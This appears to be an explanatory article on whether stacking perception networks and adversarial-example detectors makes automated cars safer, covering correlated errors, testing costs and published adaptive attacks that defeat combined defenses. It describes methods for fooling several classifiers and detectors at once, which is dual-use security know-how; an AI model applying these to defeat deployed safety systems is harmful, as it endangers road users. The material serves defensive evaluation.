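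The correlation ρ between the two networks' errors measures their dependence. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. When the networks shared their training images, ρ was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the initial parameters made almost no difference. Even for the most different pairs, when one network got a letter wrong, the other also got it wrong about 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

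Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether difficulty explains all of the correlation. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were and measured the correlation within each group. Among the most uncertain images, the correlation fell to around 0.25 for the most different pairs of networks, but statistical tests still rejected independence. Among the images on which both networks were confident, it was close to 1, so the rare confident mistakes were nearly always shared. The networks' uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, and images within one group surely vary in difficulty, but the result casts doubt on restoring independence by sorting scenes into a few categories.

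The networks were then trained with a penalty meant to make their mistakes differ. When one network chose a wrong label, the penalty discouraged the other from giving that label a high probability. A mild penalty reduced the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from over 91% to roughly 72%. Penalizing the correlation directly made it negative but improved accuracy less than the mild penalty did. Low correlation is therefore easy to get by making the networks worse, but that doesn't help a carmaker.

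With five ordinarily trained networks instead of two, all five were wrong together on about 4% of the letters. Each network was wrong on about 9%, so if their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 6 letters in a million.

The study came closest to testing different sensors in an experiment with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. Each of five networks received flat images of the digits from a different angle. The mean correlation was about 0.25. All five networks failed together on about 3% of digits, whereas multiplying their error rates predicts about 0.1%. This gap is much smaller than the one for letters, which suggests that giving networks different views reduces shared failures more than giving them different training data. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were much less accurate on this task, with error rates between 18% and 30%. The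 penalty for shared mistakes brought no further benefit.

### How a small correlation uses up the saving

Multiplication was attractive because it reduces the amount of testing, so the practical question is how much correlation a safety argument can tolerate. Suppose two systems each fail with probability p. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Each of these variables has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance between them is ρp(1 − p), and

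P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation holds because p is small in any usable system, so 1 − p is almost 1. Dividing by p² gives the dependence ratio, c ≈ 1 + ρ/p. When p is small, even a small correlation can therefore make c very large. For example, if ρ = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁵, c is about 1,000.

For reliable systems with ρ = 0.01, p² is negligible and the pair fails at a rate of about 0.01p. Adding the second system therefore reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of 100, however good the two systems are. To meet a given target for the pair, each system may fail at most 100 times as often as the pair is allowed to, so testing one system takes about a hundredth of the data needed to test the pair directly. The table shows the figures for a target of one joint failure in 10⁹ hours.

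| Error correlation ρ | Highest acceptable p per hour | Hours per error at that p | Reduction in test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 | 32,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 100-fold |
| 0.25 (different views of digits) | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 250 million | 4-fold |
| 0.58 (letters, separate training data) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 580 million | 1.7-fold |

Gottschalk and colleagues translate this into labeled camera images. They start from German accident statistics for 2019 and assume that automated cars should be ten times safer than human drivers. In their most favorable case, demonstrating that level of safety directly would take 1.5 trillion images, which would cost over a trillion euros to label. Two independent systems would need 52 million images, costing about 40 million euros at the same price per image. With ρ = 0.01 and separate test images for each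 system, they would need 37 billion images, costing around 29 billion euros. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of the inputs are rough guesses, but changing them would alter all of these totals without closing the gap between independence and a correlation of 0.01.

### The price of proving a low correlation

A manufacturer might respond that its two systems have a correlation far below 0.01. It would have to demonstrate this, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate what that would require. For the full saving, ρ must be no larger than about p, or the term ρp dominates. If the target for the pair is p_tol, then p is the square root of p_tol, and ρ must also be below that value.

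The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations N. Even if the true correlation is exactly zero, the tester can only conclude that it lies below about z/√N, where z depends on the required confidence. Setting this equal to the square root of p_tol gives

N ≈ z² / p_tol

A direct test of the whole system needs about 3/p_tol observations without a failure for 95% confidence, and z² is also about 3 at a comparable confidence level. Proving that the correlation is low enough therefore takes about as much data as the direct test it was supposed to replace. The correlation and c are both hard to measure because the evidence comes from shared failures, each of which is a failure of the whole system.

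Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had reached a similar conclusion at NASA about N-version programming. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at very high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. But a manufacturer that needs only a tenfold reduction in testing can tolerate a correlation of 0.1, which takes far less data to establish than independence.

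### Camera, lidar and radar

Gottschalk and colleagues state that their findings do not directly apply to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar. Their main networks had two or three convolutional layers and classified tiny images of single letters, digits or objects. A car's perception system has to find objects as well as name them, and its networks are far larger. Real sensors also differ in more than viewing angle. These differences could make the correlation for a car much lower than 0.25. But rain, dirt and worn components can impair several real sensors at once, and the digit test included none of them. The study is good evidence that independence needs proof, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating ρ in any particular vehicle.

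Experience with actual vehicles supports the same conclusion but does not provide a value for ρ. Werling and colleagues write that sensor performance in experiments depends strongly on the scenario, and they treat the scenario as a common cause of failure. This is the same idea as Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty. Werling and colleagues make separate estimates for each scenario, using test tracks to re-enact situations that are too rare on public roads. This removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, such as between moving and stationary obstacles. Differences within a scenario remain, since a white truck in daylight and a dark pallet at night are both stationary obstacles.

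Reliability engineers have standard models for any remaining dependence between failures, but according to Werling and colleagues, the models' parameters are hard to estimate because the failures are so rare. Engineers can sometimes calculate a worst case instead. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* does this for a nuclear reactor's two-channel protection system. Its upper limit on the joint failure rate requires only the software's average failure rate and the hardware's failure rate for each type of emergency. A similar limit for a car would be safe to use in ordinary driving, but it would be higher than the product of the individual failure rates, and a manufacturer would have to make up the difference with better sensors or more testing.

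## What changes when an attacker chooses the input?

A failure probability describes inputs that turn up by chance. If a detector misses one cone in ten thousand, few cars will ever meet a cone that it misses, because nobody selects the cones. But an attacker who wants a crash looks for a cone that every layer misses and puts it in the road, so the risk depends on whether such a cone exists and how much work it takes to find. The dependence ratio c from ordinary driving measures neither, because it is also an average over scenes that nobody picked.

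### How a rare error can be close by

A low error rate under random changes gives surprisingly little protection, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show for image classifiers. Take a small color image made of 3,072 numbers and add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each number. The noisy image typically lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original. Suppose the classifier is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong, and that it errs on a share μ = 1% of the noisy images. The distance from the original to the nearest error is then

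d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The attacker needs a change less than a twentieth the size of the noise.

Only movement toward the boundary can cause an error, and almost all of a random change in 3,072 dimensions goes in other directions. If a tester shrank the noise to a typical size of 0.23, the linear classifier's error probability would have more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. Random testing would effectively never find the error, but an attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cause it with a change of the same size.

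Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks, they found most at about the distance the formula predicts. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples. Its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

### Trying a thousand candidates

An attacker who doesn't know the right direction can still try many candidates. Suppose n independent layers each let through a share p of candidates. The probability that at least one of N independent candidates gets past all of them is

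1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

according to Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a mathematical study of cyberattacks. For three layers that each pass 1 in 10, an attacker with 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of success, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance.

How hard it is to make this many tries depends on where the attacker makes them. On a public road, the attacker has to place a cone and wait for a car each time, but in a simulator running a copy of the car's software, each try takes only computing time.

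Lohn is more optimistic about the formula, because adding a layer of the same quality multiplies the number of candidates an attacker needs by ten. Even if ten defenses each fail 43% of the time, five independent attempts have a total success probability of only 0.001. This is a real advantage against attackers who can only guess, provided that the layers are also independent.

The formula's accuracy for an actual search depends on how the successful candidates are spread over the scenes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They compared one random choice of rotation and shift, the worst of ten random choices, and an exhaustive check of 775 combinations. The table gives the share of MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs that the networks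 got wrong.

| Network | One random choice | Worst of 10 | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 5.8% | 26.7% | 74.0% |
| Digits, trained to resist small pixel changes | 12.0% | 48.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits, trained on random rotations and shifts | 0.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Photographs, standard training | 39.1% | 79.9% | 97.2% |

If tries on the same digit were independent, ten of them at 5.8% would succeed 45% of the time, not 27%. Some digits have many rotations that fool the network, and others have few or none. Write r(x) for the share of candidates that succeed in scene x. Random search with N candidates then succeeds with probability

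E[1 − (1 − r(x))ᴺ]

As N grows, this approaches the share of scenes in which r(x) is above zero, which may be far below 100%. The expression inside the brackets is concave in r, so its average never exceeds its value at the average r. If a stack passes 1 candidate in 1,000 overall, random search with 1,000 tries therefore succeeds at most 63% of the time in a scene the attacker did not choose, and it reaches 63% only if r(x) is the same in every scene. If the stack instead passes every candidate in one scene in 1,000 and none in the rest, 1,000 tries do no better than one.

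An attacker who can also choose the scene gets around this limit. If one street corner in 1,000 is vulnerable, simulating 1,000 randomly chosen corners gives a 63% chance of finding at least one where the attack works.

### One search against all the layers

Random search does not use all the information that a white-box attacker has. Let δ stand for the changes the attacker makes, such as the dents in the cone, and let Fᵢ(δ) be how far layer i is from failing, with a negative value meaning that the layer fails. For the camera network, Fᵢ could be its confidence score for the cone minus the threshold below which the software discards the box.

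The simplest joint attack adds these quantities and minimizes the total:

minimize F₁(δ) + F₂(δ) + F₃(δ)

The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change alters the total fastest, and takes a small step that lowers the total. If the step takes δ outside the attack budget, the attacker moves δ back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker then repeats the process. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 such steps.

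A filter that rounds colors has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, so Athalye and colleagues approximate one. They run the filter normally to compute the network's output, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when they compute the direction of the next step. This works because such a filter is meant to preserve the picture. The approximation makes the steps less accurate, so the attacker needs more of them.

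Adding the objectives has a flaw. Suppose one cone gives the three layers the values −5, −4 and +1, and another gives −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The first has the lower total, −8 against −0.3, but the third layer stops it, while the second cone gets past all three. An attacker can avoid the problem by minimizing the largest value instead:

minimize max(F₁(δ), F₂(δ), F₃(δ))

The maximum is negative exactly when every layer fails. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls for objectives that match attack success in this way, because otherwise even a perfect search may return an attack that fails. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) likewise defines the optimal attack on a set of classifiers as the noise that minimizes the highest accuracy among them.

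*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of altering an image to fool four digit classifiers at once. Minimizing the average objective fooled two of the networks on about 99% or more of images, but the other two on only 59% and 65%, and all four at once on 48%. The maximum-based attack, under the same limit on pixel changes, fooled every network on at least 92% of images and all four at once on 90%. It gave each network a weight and kept shifting weight toward whichever was hardest to fool. One network's weight rose to 0.45 early in the search and fell to 0.3 once the attack had made progress against it.

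In both experiments, multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the four networks underestimates its joint success rate. The product is 38% for the average-based attack, whose joint rate was 48%, and 85% for the maximum-based attack, whose joint rate was 90%. The increase from 48% to 90% matters more than either gap, because the networks and the budget were the same and only the search had improved.

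Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. When Engstrom and colleagues used gradients to look for harmful rotations and shifts, the search got stuck and fooled the standard digit network on only 20% of images. Ten random tries fooled it on more, and checking every combination fooled it on 74%. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that there is none.

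### Solving the layers one at a time

Feedback helps an attacker even without gradients. Suppose again that three layers each let through 1 candidate in 10, but the attacker now sees each layer's verdict separately. If the attacker can solve one layer, keep that part of the solution and move on to the next, each layer takes 10 tries on average. Lohn gives the expected number of failed tries as

n(1 − p)/p = 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27

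Including the three successes, the total is 30 tries, compared with an average of 1,000 for blind guessing. A fourth layer would add only 10 tries to this total, but would multiply the blind-guessing average by ten.

The saving depends on the attacker keeping earlier progress. A thief who has learned one password still knows it while working on the next, but dents that fool the lidar may undo the effect of those that fooled the camera. The attacker then has to alternate between layers or search for dents that fool them all at once. The count of 30 is therefore a favorable case for the attacker, and it applies best when different features of the attack affect different layers.

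Failed tries can also expose the attacker. If each one carries a 5% risk of detection, a single attacker gets past the three layers undetected about a third of the time. Lohn considers a stronger defense with 15 layers, each of which takes 20 tries on average to break, again with a 5% detection rate, and calculates that 100,000 attackers would have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one breach. But this calculation assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the number of failures varies, and some attackers get through with far fewer than average. About 4.5 in 100,000 get through undetected, so the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. The defender would need 22 layers to bring it below 5%. Extra layers and better detection still help a great deal, as Lohn concludes, but not against an attacker who practices on a private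 copy, where the defender can't detect failed tries.

Hiding a defense's verdicts makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that return only a label. One existing defense, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier ones and rejects those that look like steps of the same attack. An earlier attack evaded Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues evaded it without that feedback, by training an attack through trial and error to adjust both how it searches and how it disguises itself. They also built a defense that fully withstood the earlier attack. They conclude that tests against attackers who don't adapt are unreliable, and that defenses need to adapt too.

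### Attackers who change plans

In *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (2026), Ling, Černý and colleagues use game theory to model an attacker who reacts to each success and failure. The attacker has several routes to one target, each with its own sequence of controls. A failed attempt usually makes the same control harder to break, as when a login page locks out someone who keeps guessing.

In one example from Ling and colleagues, an attacker can choose between two routes. The first allows two attempts, with success probabilities of 0.8 and then 0.6, and the second allows one attempt, with probability 0.7. An attacker who stays on the first route succeeds 92% of the time. One who switches after the first failure, and returns if the second route fails too, succeeds 97.6% of the time. Ling and colleagues also prove that when a defense is optimal against a greedy attacker, who considers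 only the next step, there is no general limit on how much a better attacker can exploit it.

A defender who counts one shared control as several separate ones would also overrate the protection. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, give an example in which an attacker makes the same error. The attacker can take a slow but certain route or break a control that opens 20 quick alternatives, each with a 10% chance of success, and faster success earns a higher payoff. An attacker who plans as though each alternative had its own copy of the control takes the slow route, for an expected payoff of 0.0821. The best plan is to break the shared control once and try the alternatives in turn, for an expected payoff of 0.1769.

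These games cover feedback but not the dented cone, because each attempt targets one control. Tan and colleagues also consider targets that fall only after the attacker has broken several controls in any order, which is closer to a vehicle's stack. Finding the best plan then becomes weakly NP-hard, so no known method always finds it quickly when the numbers involved are large. This difficulty gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can succeed without the best plan.

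### Vulnerability rates and two bounds

To compare layers under attack, a tester needs a rate that reflects the attacker's ability to choose. Let A(x) be the set of attacks that the budget allows in scene x. One attack means everything the attacker does in that scene, so a sticker combined with a laser counts as a single attack. Write Aᵢ(x) for the attacks in A(x) that defeat layer i when it runs as part of the stack. The layer's *vulnerability rate* is the share of scenes in which at least one such attack exists:

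qᵢ = P(Aᵢ(x) is not empty)

The *joint success rate* J is the share of scenes in which at least one attack defeats every layer:

J = P(A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(x) is not empty)

For a single classifier, qᵢ is what Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) call adversarial risk in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

**J never exceeds the smallest q.** Suppose some attack defeats all the layers in scene x. That attack belongs to every set Aᵢ(x), so none of these sets is empty, and every layer is vulnerable in x. Each scene that counts toward J therefore also counts toward q₁, q₂ and all the others. Hence

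J ≤ min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

This proof holds whether or not the layers fail independently. If an attacker can defeat one layer in only 2% of scenes, the whole stack fails in at most 2% of scenes, however poor the other layers are.

**J never exceeds the product of the q's if the vulnerabilities are independent.** By the same reasoning, J is at most the probability that all the layers are vulnerable in the same scene. If vulnerability to each layer is independent of vulnerability to the others across scenes, that probability equals the product, so

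J ≤ q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

For three or more layers, checking independence in pairs is not enough, for the same reason as with ordinary failures.

If the layers' failures are not independent, J can exceed the product, as the joint failure rate did in ordinary driving when the same scenes were hard for both systems. For example, if two layers are vulnerable in the same half of all scenes, and one attack defeats both layers in each of those scenes, J is 0.5, while the product is 0.25.

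J can also fall to zero while every q is 1. Imagine a camera network that misses a cone only if its surface is very shiny, and an attack detector that misses the attack only if the surface is matte. An attacker can defeat either layer in every scene, but no cone is both shiny and matte. The two effects are easiest to see in one formula for two layers:

J = k · c · q₁ · q₂

Here c is the dependence ratio, calculated from vulnerabilities instead of ordinary failures. The factor k is the fraction of scenes with both layers vulnerable in which a single attack defeats both. c rises above 1 when the two layers tend to be vulnerable in the same scenes, and k falls below 1 when the attacks that defeat each layer are incompatible in some of those scenes.

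A designer should want a low k, because a stack can then do better than its layers' separate records suggest. Dbouk and Shanbhag analyze the same situation for a system that picks one of two classifiers at random for each image. In the ideal case, an attacker can always fool either classifier but never both with the same image. This system still fails half the time, because the attacker may guess correctly which classifier will run. A stack that fails only when both classifiers are fooled would never fail in this case.

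Dbouk and Shanbhag note, however, that incompatibility is hard to make common in practice because attacks tend to transfer between classifiers. A larger budget also raises k. An attacker who can use a sticker against the camera and a laser against the lidar no longer needs one object to fool both sensors, as long as the two attacks don't interfere with each other.

### Why the product of static rates is wrong

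A layer's *static pass rate* is the share of static attacks that get past it. The three layers that each stop 90% of attacks have static pass rates of 0.1, and multiplying them gives 0.001. Suppose a stronger attacker, optimizing against each layer separately, finds a successful attack in 95%, 90% and 92% of scenes. The product becomes

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79

which is almost 800 times as large. Both calculations are correct multiplications for the same three layers, but only the second is a bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve, and only if the vulnerabilities are independent.

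The static product is not an upper limit on the share of scenes that are vulnerable. If a static attack within the budget gets past a layer, the scene is vulnerable at that layer, so the layer's static pass rate can't be higher than its vulnerability rate, but it can be much lower. The digit network trained to resist small pixel changes failed on 12% of random rotations and shifts, but Engstrom and colleagues could fool it on 98.8% of images by choosing the rotation and shift for each one. Testing the complete stack with static attacks would remove the independence assumption but not this problem, because no one would be searching for an attack that defeats all the layers.

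With vulnerability rates this high, the independence assumption hardly matters. The three layers resist every attack in 5%, 10% and 8% of scenes. These shares add up to 23%, so all three layers are vulnerable together in at least 77% of scenes. The upper limit is 90%, because the second layer resists every attack in the other 10%. Multiplying the three vulnerability rates, which assumes independence, gives 79%, near the bottom of that range. The joint success rate could be well below 79% only if attacks on different layers were incompatible.

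The next table assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent and that a single attack can defeat all the layers wherever every layer is vulnerable, so the product is exact.

| Vulnerability rate of each layer | Joint success rate with three layers | Layers needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 688 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 |

Weak layers therefore add little protection even when their failure rates can be multiplied. No manufacturer will install 66 layers, and each one would add false alarms. Strong layers can help much more. The digit network trained on random rotations and shifts was vulnerable on only 4.2% of images, and three independent layers of that quality would fail together on about 7 in 100,000. But the 4.2% covers only attacks that rotate and shift the image. When Engstrom and colleagues also let the attacker change pixels,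 the total damage was roughly the sum of the damage from each kind of change.

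## What happened when combined defenses of image classifiers were attacked as a whole?

In 2017, He and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic test of whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combined defenses for image classifiers, with full knowledge of each, and defeated all three. The claim that stacks of weak defenses stay weak goes back to this study.

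He and colleagues drew 100 test images each from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR10 photographs and dropped any that the classifier already got wrong. For each remaining image x, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + λ · J(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. J is a penalty that shrinks as the defense gets closer to giving the wrong answer, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The three attacks differed mainly in how J accounted for the parts of the defense. The search had no limit on distortion, so the amount the attacker needed measures the defense's strength.

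### Two filters and a comparison

Feature squeezing combines two filters that should complement each other. Rounding the colors removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, removes large changes to a few. The defense runs the classifier on the original image and both filtered versions, and rejects the image if any two of the three sets of label probabilities differ too much. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy on a test set that was half ordinary and half adversarial images, so at most about 0.5% of those static attacks got through.

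He and colleagues first attacked the filters one at a time. On digits, rounding to pure black and white raised the average distortion from 1.38 to 3.86, while the median filter made almost no difference. To beat the combination, they ran two copies of the classifier during the search, one on the plain image and one on the smoothed image, and followed both gradients equally. They left the rounding filter out of this step because it has no useful gradient, but kept only images that passed the full comparison, including rounding. They succeeded on every digit, with an average distortion of 4.76. That is equivalent to flipping about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, compared with 15 for rounding alone and 2 for an undefended classifier.

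For the photographs, beating the combination took a distortion of 0.601, less than the 0.945 for rounding alone. This is odd because an image that gets past the comparison must receive nearly the same label probabilities before and after rounding, so it should nearly always beat the rounding filter too. The likely explanation is that the search against rounding alone was poor. It did not account for the filter when choosing its steps and, as He and colleagues put it, relied on stumbling across images that still worked after rounding. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates how strong that layer was. By the defense's own measure, the altered photographs were also less suspicious than the originals, with an average difference score of 0.168 against 0.225.

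### Twenty-one classifiers that have to agree

Another of the three defenses combines one generalist classifier, which covers all ten digits, with 20 specialists that each cover only some of them. Its designers chose each specialist's digits based on which ones tend to be confused under attack. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit all choose that digit, the defense accepts the answer with full confidence. Otherwise it takes a majority vote and can reject the image if the vote is too divided. The designers assumed that no attacker could fool all of the classifiers at once.

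He and colleagues picked a wrong label at random for each image and added up the penalties of all the classifiers able to give that label:

‖x′ − x‖² + λ · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y\*)

Here y\* is the chosen label and Fⱼ is one of the classifiers. After the attack, all the classifiers agreed on the wrong digit for every image. The average distortion was 2.50, or 81% more than the 1.38 for an ordinary classifier. Some of that increase may not be due to the defense, because forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error, and the 1.38 figure seems to come from attacks in which any error counted as a success. When the randomly chosen label happened to be a common confusion, which the specialists were meant to catch, the attack needed a distortion of only 1.86.

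### Three unrelated detectors

The last combination is closest to how a carmaker might add protection over time. He and colleagues took three attack detectors that different groups had designed separately and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The detectors are named here after their first authors. Gong's and Metzen's are networks trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, using the image itself in Gong's case and the classifier's inner layers in Metzen's. Feinman's checks whether the values in the classifier's last hidden layer look typical of ordinary images.

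Let Dⱼ(x) be positive when detector j raises an alarm, and let D(x) be the largest of the three values. He and colleagues built a new classifier G, which gives the ordinary labels the same scores as before and adds one extra label, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

If any detector raises an alarm, D(x) is positive and the extra label, "adversarial", gets the highest score. Otherwise, an ordinary label wins. An attacker can therefore fool the classifier and all three detectors at once by using a standard search to make G choose any wrong label except "adversarial". The average distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over a photograph, a distortion of 0.18 changes each color value by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. He et al. report that the strongest detector alone required nearly as much distortion.

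| Defense | Images | Distortion, no defense | Strongest filter alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and generalist | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

### Transfer between the detectors

He et al. suspected that attacks transferring between detectors made the attacker's work easier. They built attacks against each detector separately and counted how many also got past the other two.

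| Attack built against | Gets past Gong | Gets past Metzen | Gets past Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

When an attacker knew only about the Metzen detector and did not try to fool the Gong and Feinman detectors, 51% of the resulting images still got past Gong and 92% got past Feinman, so at least 43% must have got past both. If these two detectors had each let through 10% of attacks, like the layers in the one-in-a-thousand calculation, and failed independently, only 1% of the images would have got past both.

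That gap could come from weak individual detectors or from dependence between them, and the table only partly separates the two causes. Feinman's detector stopped almost none of the attacks built against the other two, but it may be weak against any careful attack. The Gong column is better evidence of dependence, because the pass rate there rises from 21% for attacks built against Feinman's detector to 51% for attacks built against Metzen's. Gong's and Metzen's detectors work in similar ways, so it makes sense that they share weaknesses.

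### What the 2017 study leaves open

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defenses doesn't make a classifier much more robust. Their results can be read somewhat more favorably, because fooling the full combination always took more distortion than fooling an undefended classifier, and more than three times as much for feature squeezing on digits. Because they let the distortion grow until the attack worked, they didn't measure how often an attacker with a fixed limit would fail. A cap of 4 on the digits, for example, would still allow many attacks that beat the rounding filter but would rule out many of those that beat the combination. Whether such a cap is realistic depends on what a person would notice, and He and colleagues considered even the larger changes very small.

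The images were also tiny, each sample had at most 100 of them, and the attacker knew every parameter. None of the attacks had to work after the image was printed and photographed from a moving car. The study shows that an attacker with full knowledge can find one input that defeats several quite different defenses, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a physical system.

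### Would more layers, and more diverse ones, be enough?

In *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, Meng, Su and colleagues at the University of South Carolina objected that He and colleagues had combined too few defenses. The paper describes the earlier combinations as having fewer than three members, but the specialist defense had 21 classifiers. The paper's own system, Athena, combines 72 weak defenses. Each one transforms the image, for instance by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, then classifies the result with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. Athena then combines the 72 answers, for example by majority vote.

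Athena did very well against static attacks. Meng and colleagues tested it with nine attack methods at three strengths each, all aimed at an undefended digit classifier. The largest gain was from 3% accuracy without Athena to 99% with it. Against one strong attack, 47 of the 72 members were right less than half the time, but most ways of combining the members still gave over 75% accuracy. Athena therefore provided the benefit expected from the multiplication argument when the attacker ignored the defense.

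The next test used an attacker who knew the whole system. Aiming to fool 65 of the 72 members, the attacker picked one at random, altered the image to fool it, checked which others had also been fooled, and repeated the process with one that hadn't. Under the loosest limit on changes, the vote's accuracy fell to 6%, and an average image fooled about 63 members. Building an image took only two to four rounds on average, so a change aimed at one member must usually have fooled many others too, even though each used a different transformation.

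Meng and colleagues point out that these attacks were slow, at about ten minutes per image, and that they badly distorted the images. By the same measure used for distortion, the average change was 85% as large as the image itself. An additional detector caught 89.8% of the attack images, and with it the system handled more than 90% of attacks correctly at nearly every limit. But the attacker had not tried to fool this detector, so the 89.8% is a static result and can't be combined with the adaptive results for the other layers as if they measured the same thing.

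The revised paper, *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020), drops "can be strong" from the title and adds CIFAR100, a set of small color photographs in 100 categories. It also identifies the detector as an adaptation of Feinman's published code. In the test by He and colleagues, Feinman's detector had let through more than 90% of the attacks built against either of the other two detectors.

With 22 members on CIFAR100, the same step-by-step attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of images under a tight limit and on 71.8% under the loosest one. At most limits, the defended system's error rate was 10 to 20 percentage points lower than an undefended network's. Under the loosest limit, building an image took 34 seconds, 170 times as long as a static attack. The extra time hardly matters to someone preparing an attack in advance.

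Even this attacker was not very strong. Each round took a single large step along the gradient, a method that He and colleagues had warned can fail where attacks with many small steps succeed. Meng and colleagues also tried a true joint search, which averaged the objectives of all the members, but it modeled the transformations as random rotations, shifts and noise instead of using each member's own. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew more of the members. None of these attacks followed the gradients of all 22 members through their actual transformations, so 71.8% is a lower limit on Athena's vulnerability at that distortion.

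Diversity was still useful when the defense's inner workings stayed secret. When the attacker could see only the system's final labels and had at most 5,000 queries per image, the image changes that fooled it were on average about 1.4 to 16 times as large as those that fooled an undefended network.

### Defenses that had already passed adaptive tests

By 2020, most designers were testing their defenses against adaptive attacks before publishing them. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from the leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one without needing new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without properly adapting it to their own.

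Three of the thirteen defenses combined several networks. For one of them, Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks with a reward for disagreeing about the less likely labels, so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the others. They reported that the networks still labeled 48% of photographs correctly when an attacker could change each color value by up to 1% of its range. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same networks under the same limit with a more thorough search. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, then using 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%, and finally making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original. After a few repetitions, the networks got every image wrong, which showed that the original 48% was mostly due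 to an incomplete search.

Verma and Swami based a defense on error-correcting codes. Every label has a code of zeros and ones, each network predicts one digit, and the system chooses the label with the closest code. It should therefore still choose the right label when a few networks are fooled. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy when the attacker could change each color value by about 3% of its range. They also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 50%, which should have been a warning, because at that limit an attacker can turn every image the same plain gray and leave a classifier no way to tell them apart. The defense passed the networks' outputs through a series of functions that made the gradients numerically unstable, so the original attack had followed bad directions. Tramèr and colleagues removed those functions, aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn from several starting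 points, and cut the accuracy at the 3% limit to under 5%.

The last of the three, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that compute at different levels of numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest joint attack they could think of, which targeted the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this was the wrong objective, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks to win the vote. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not try a better one.

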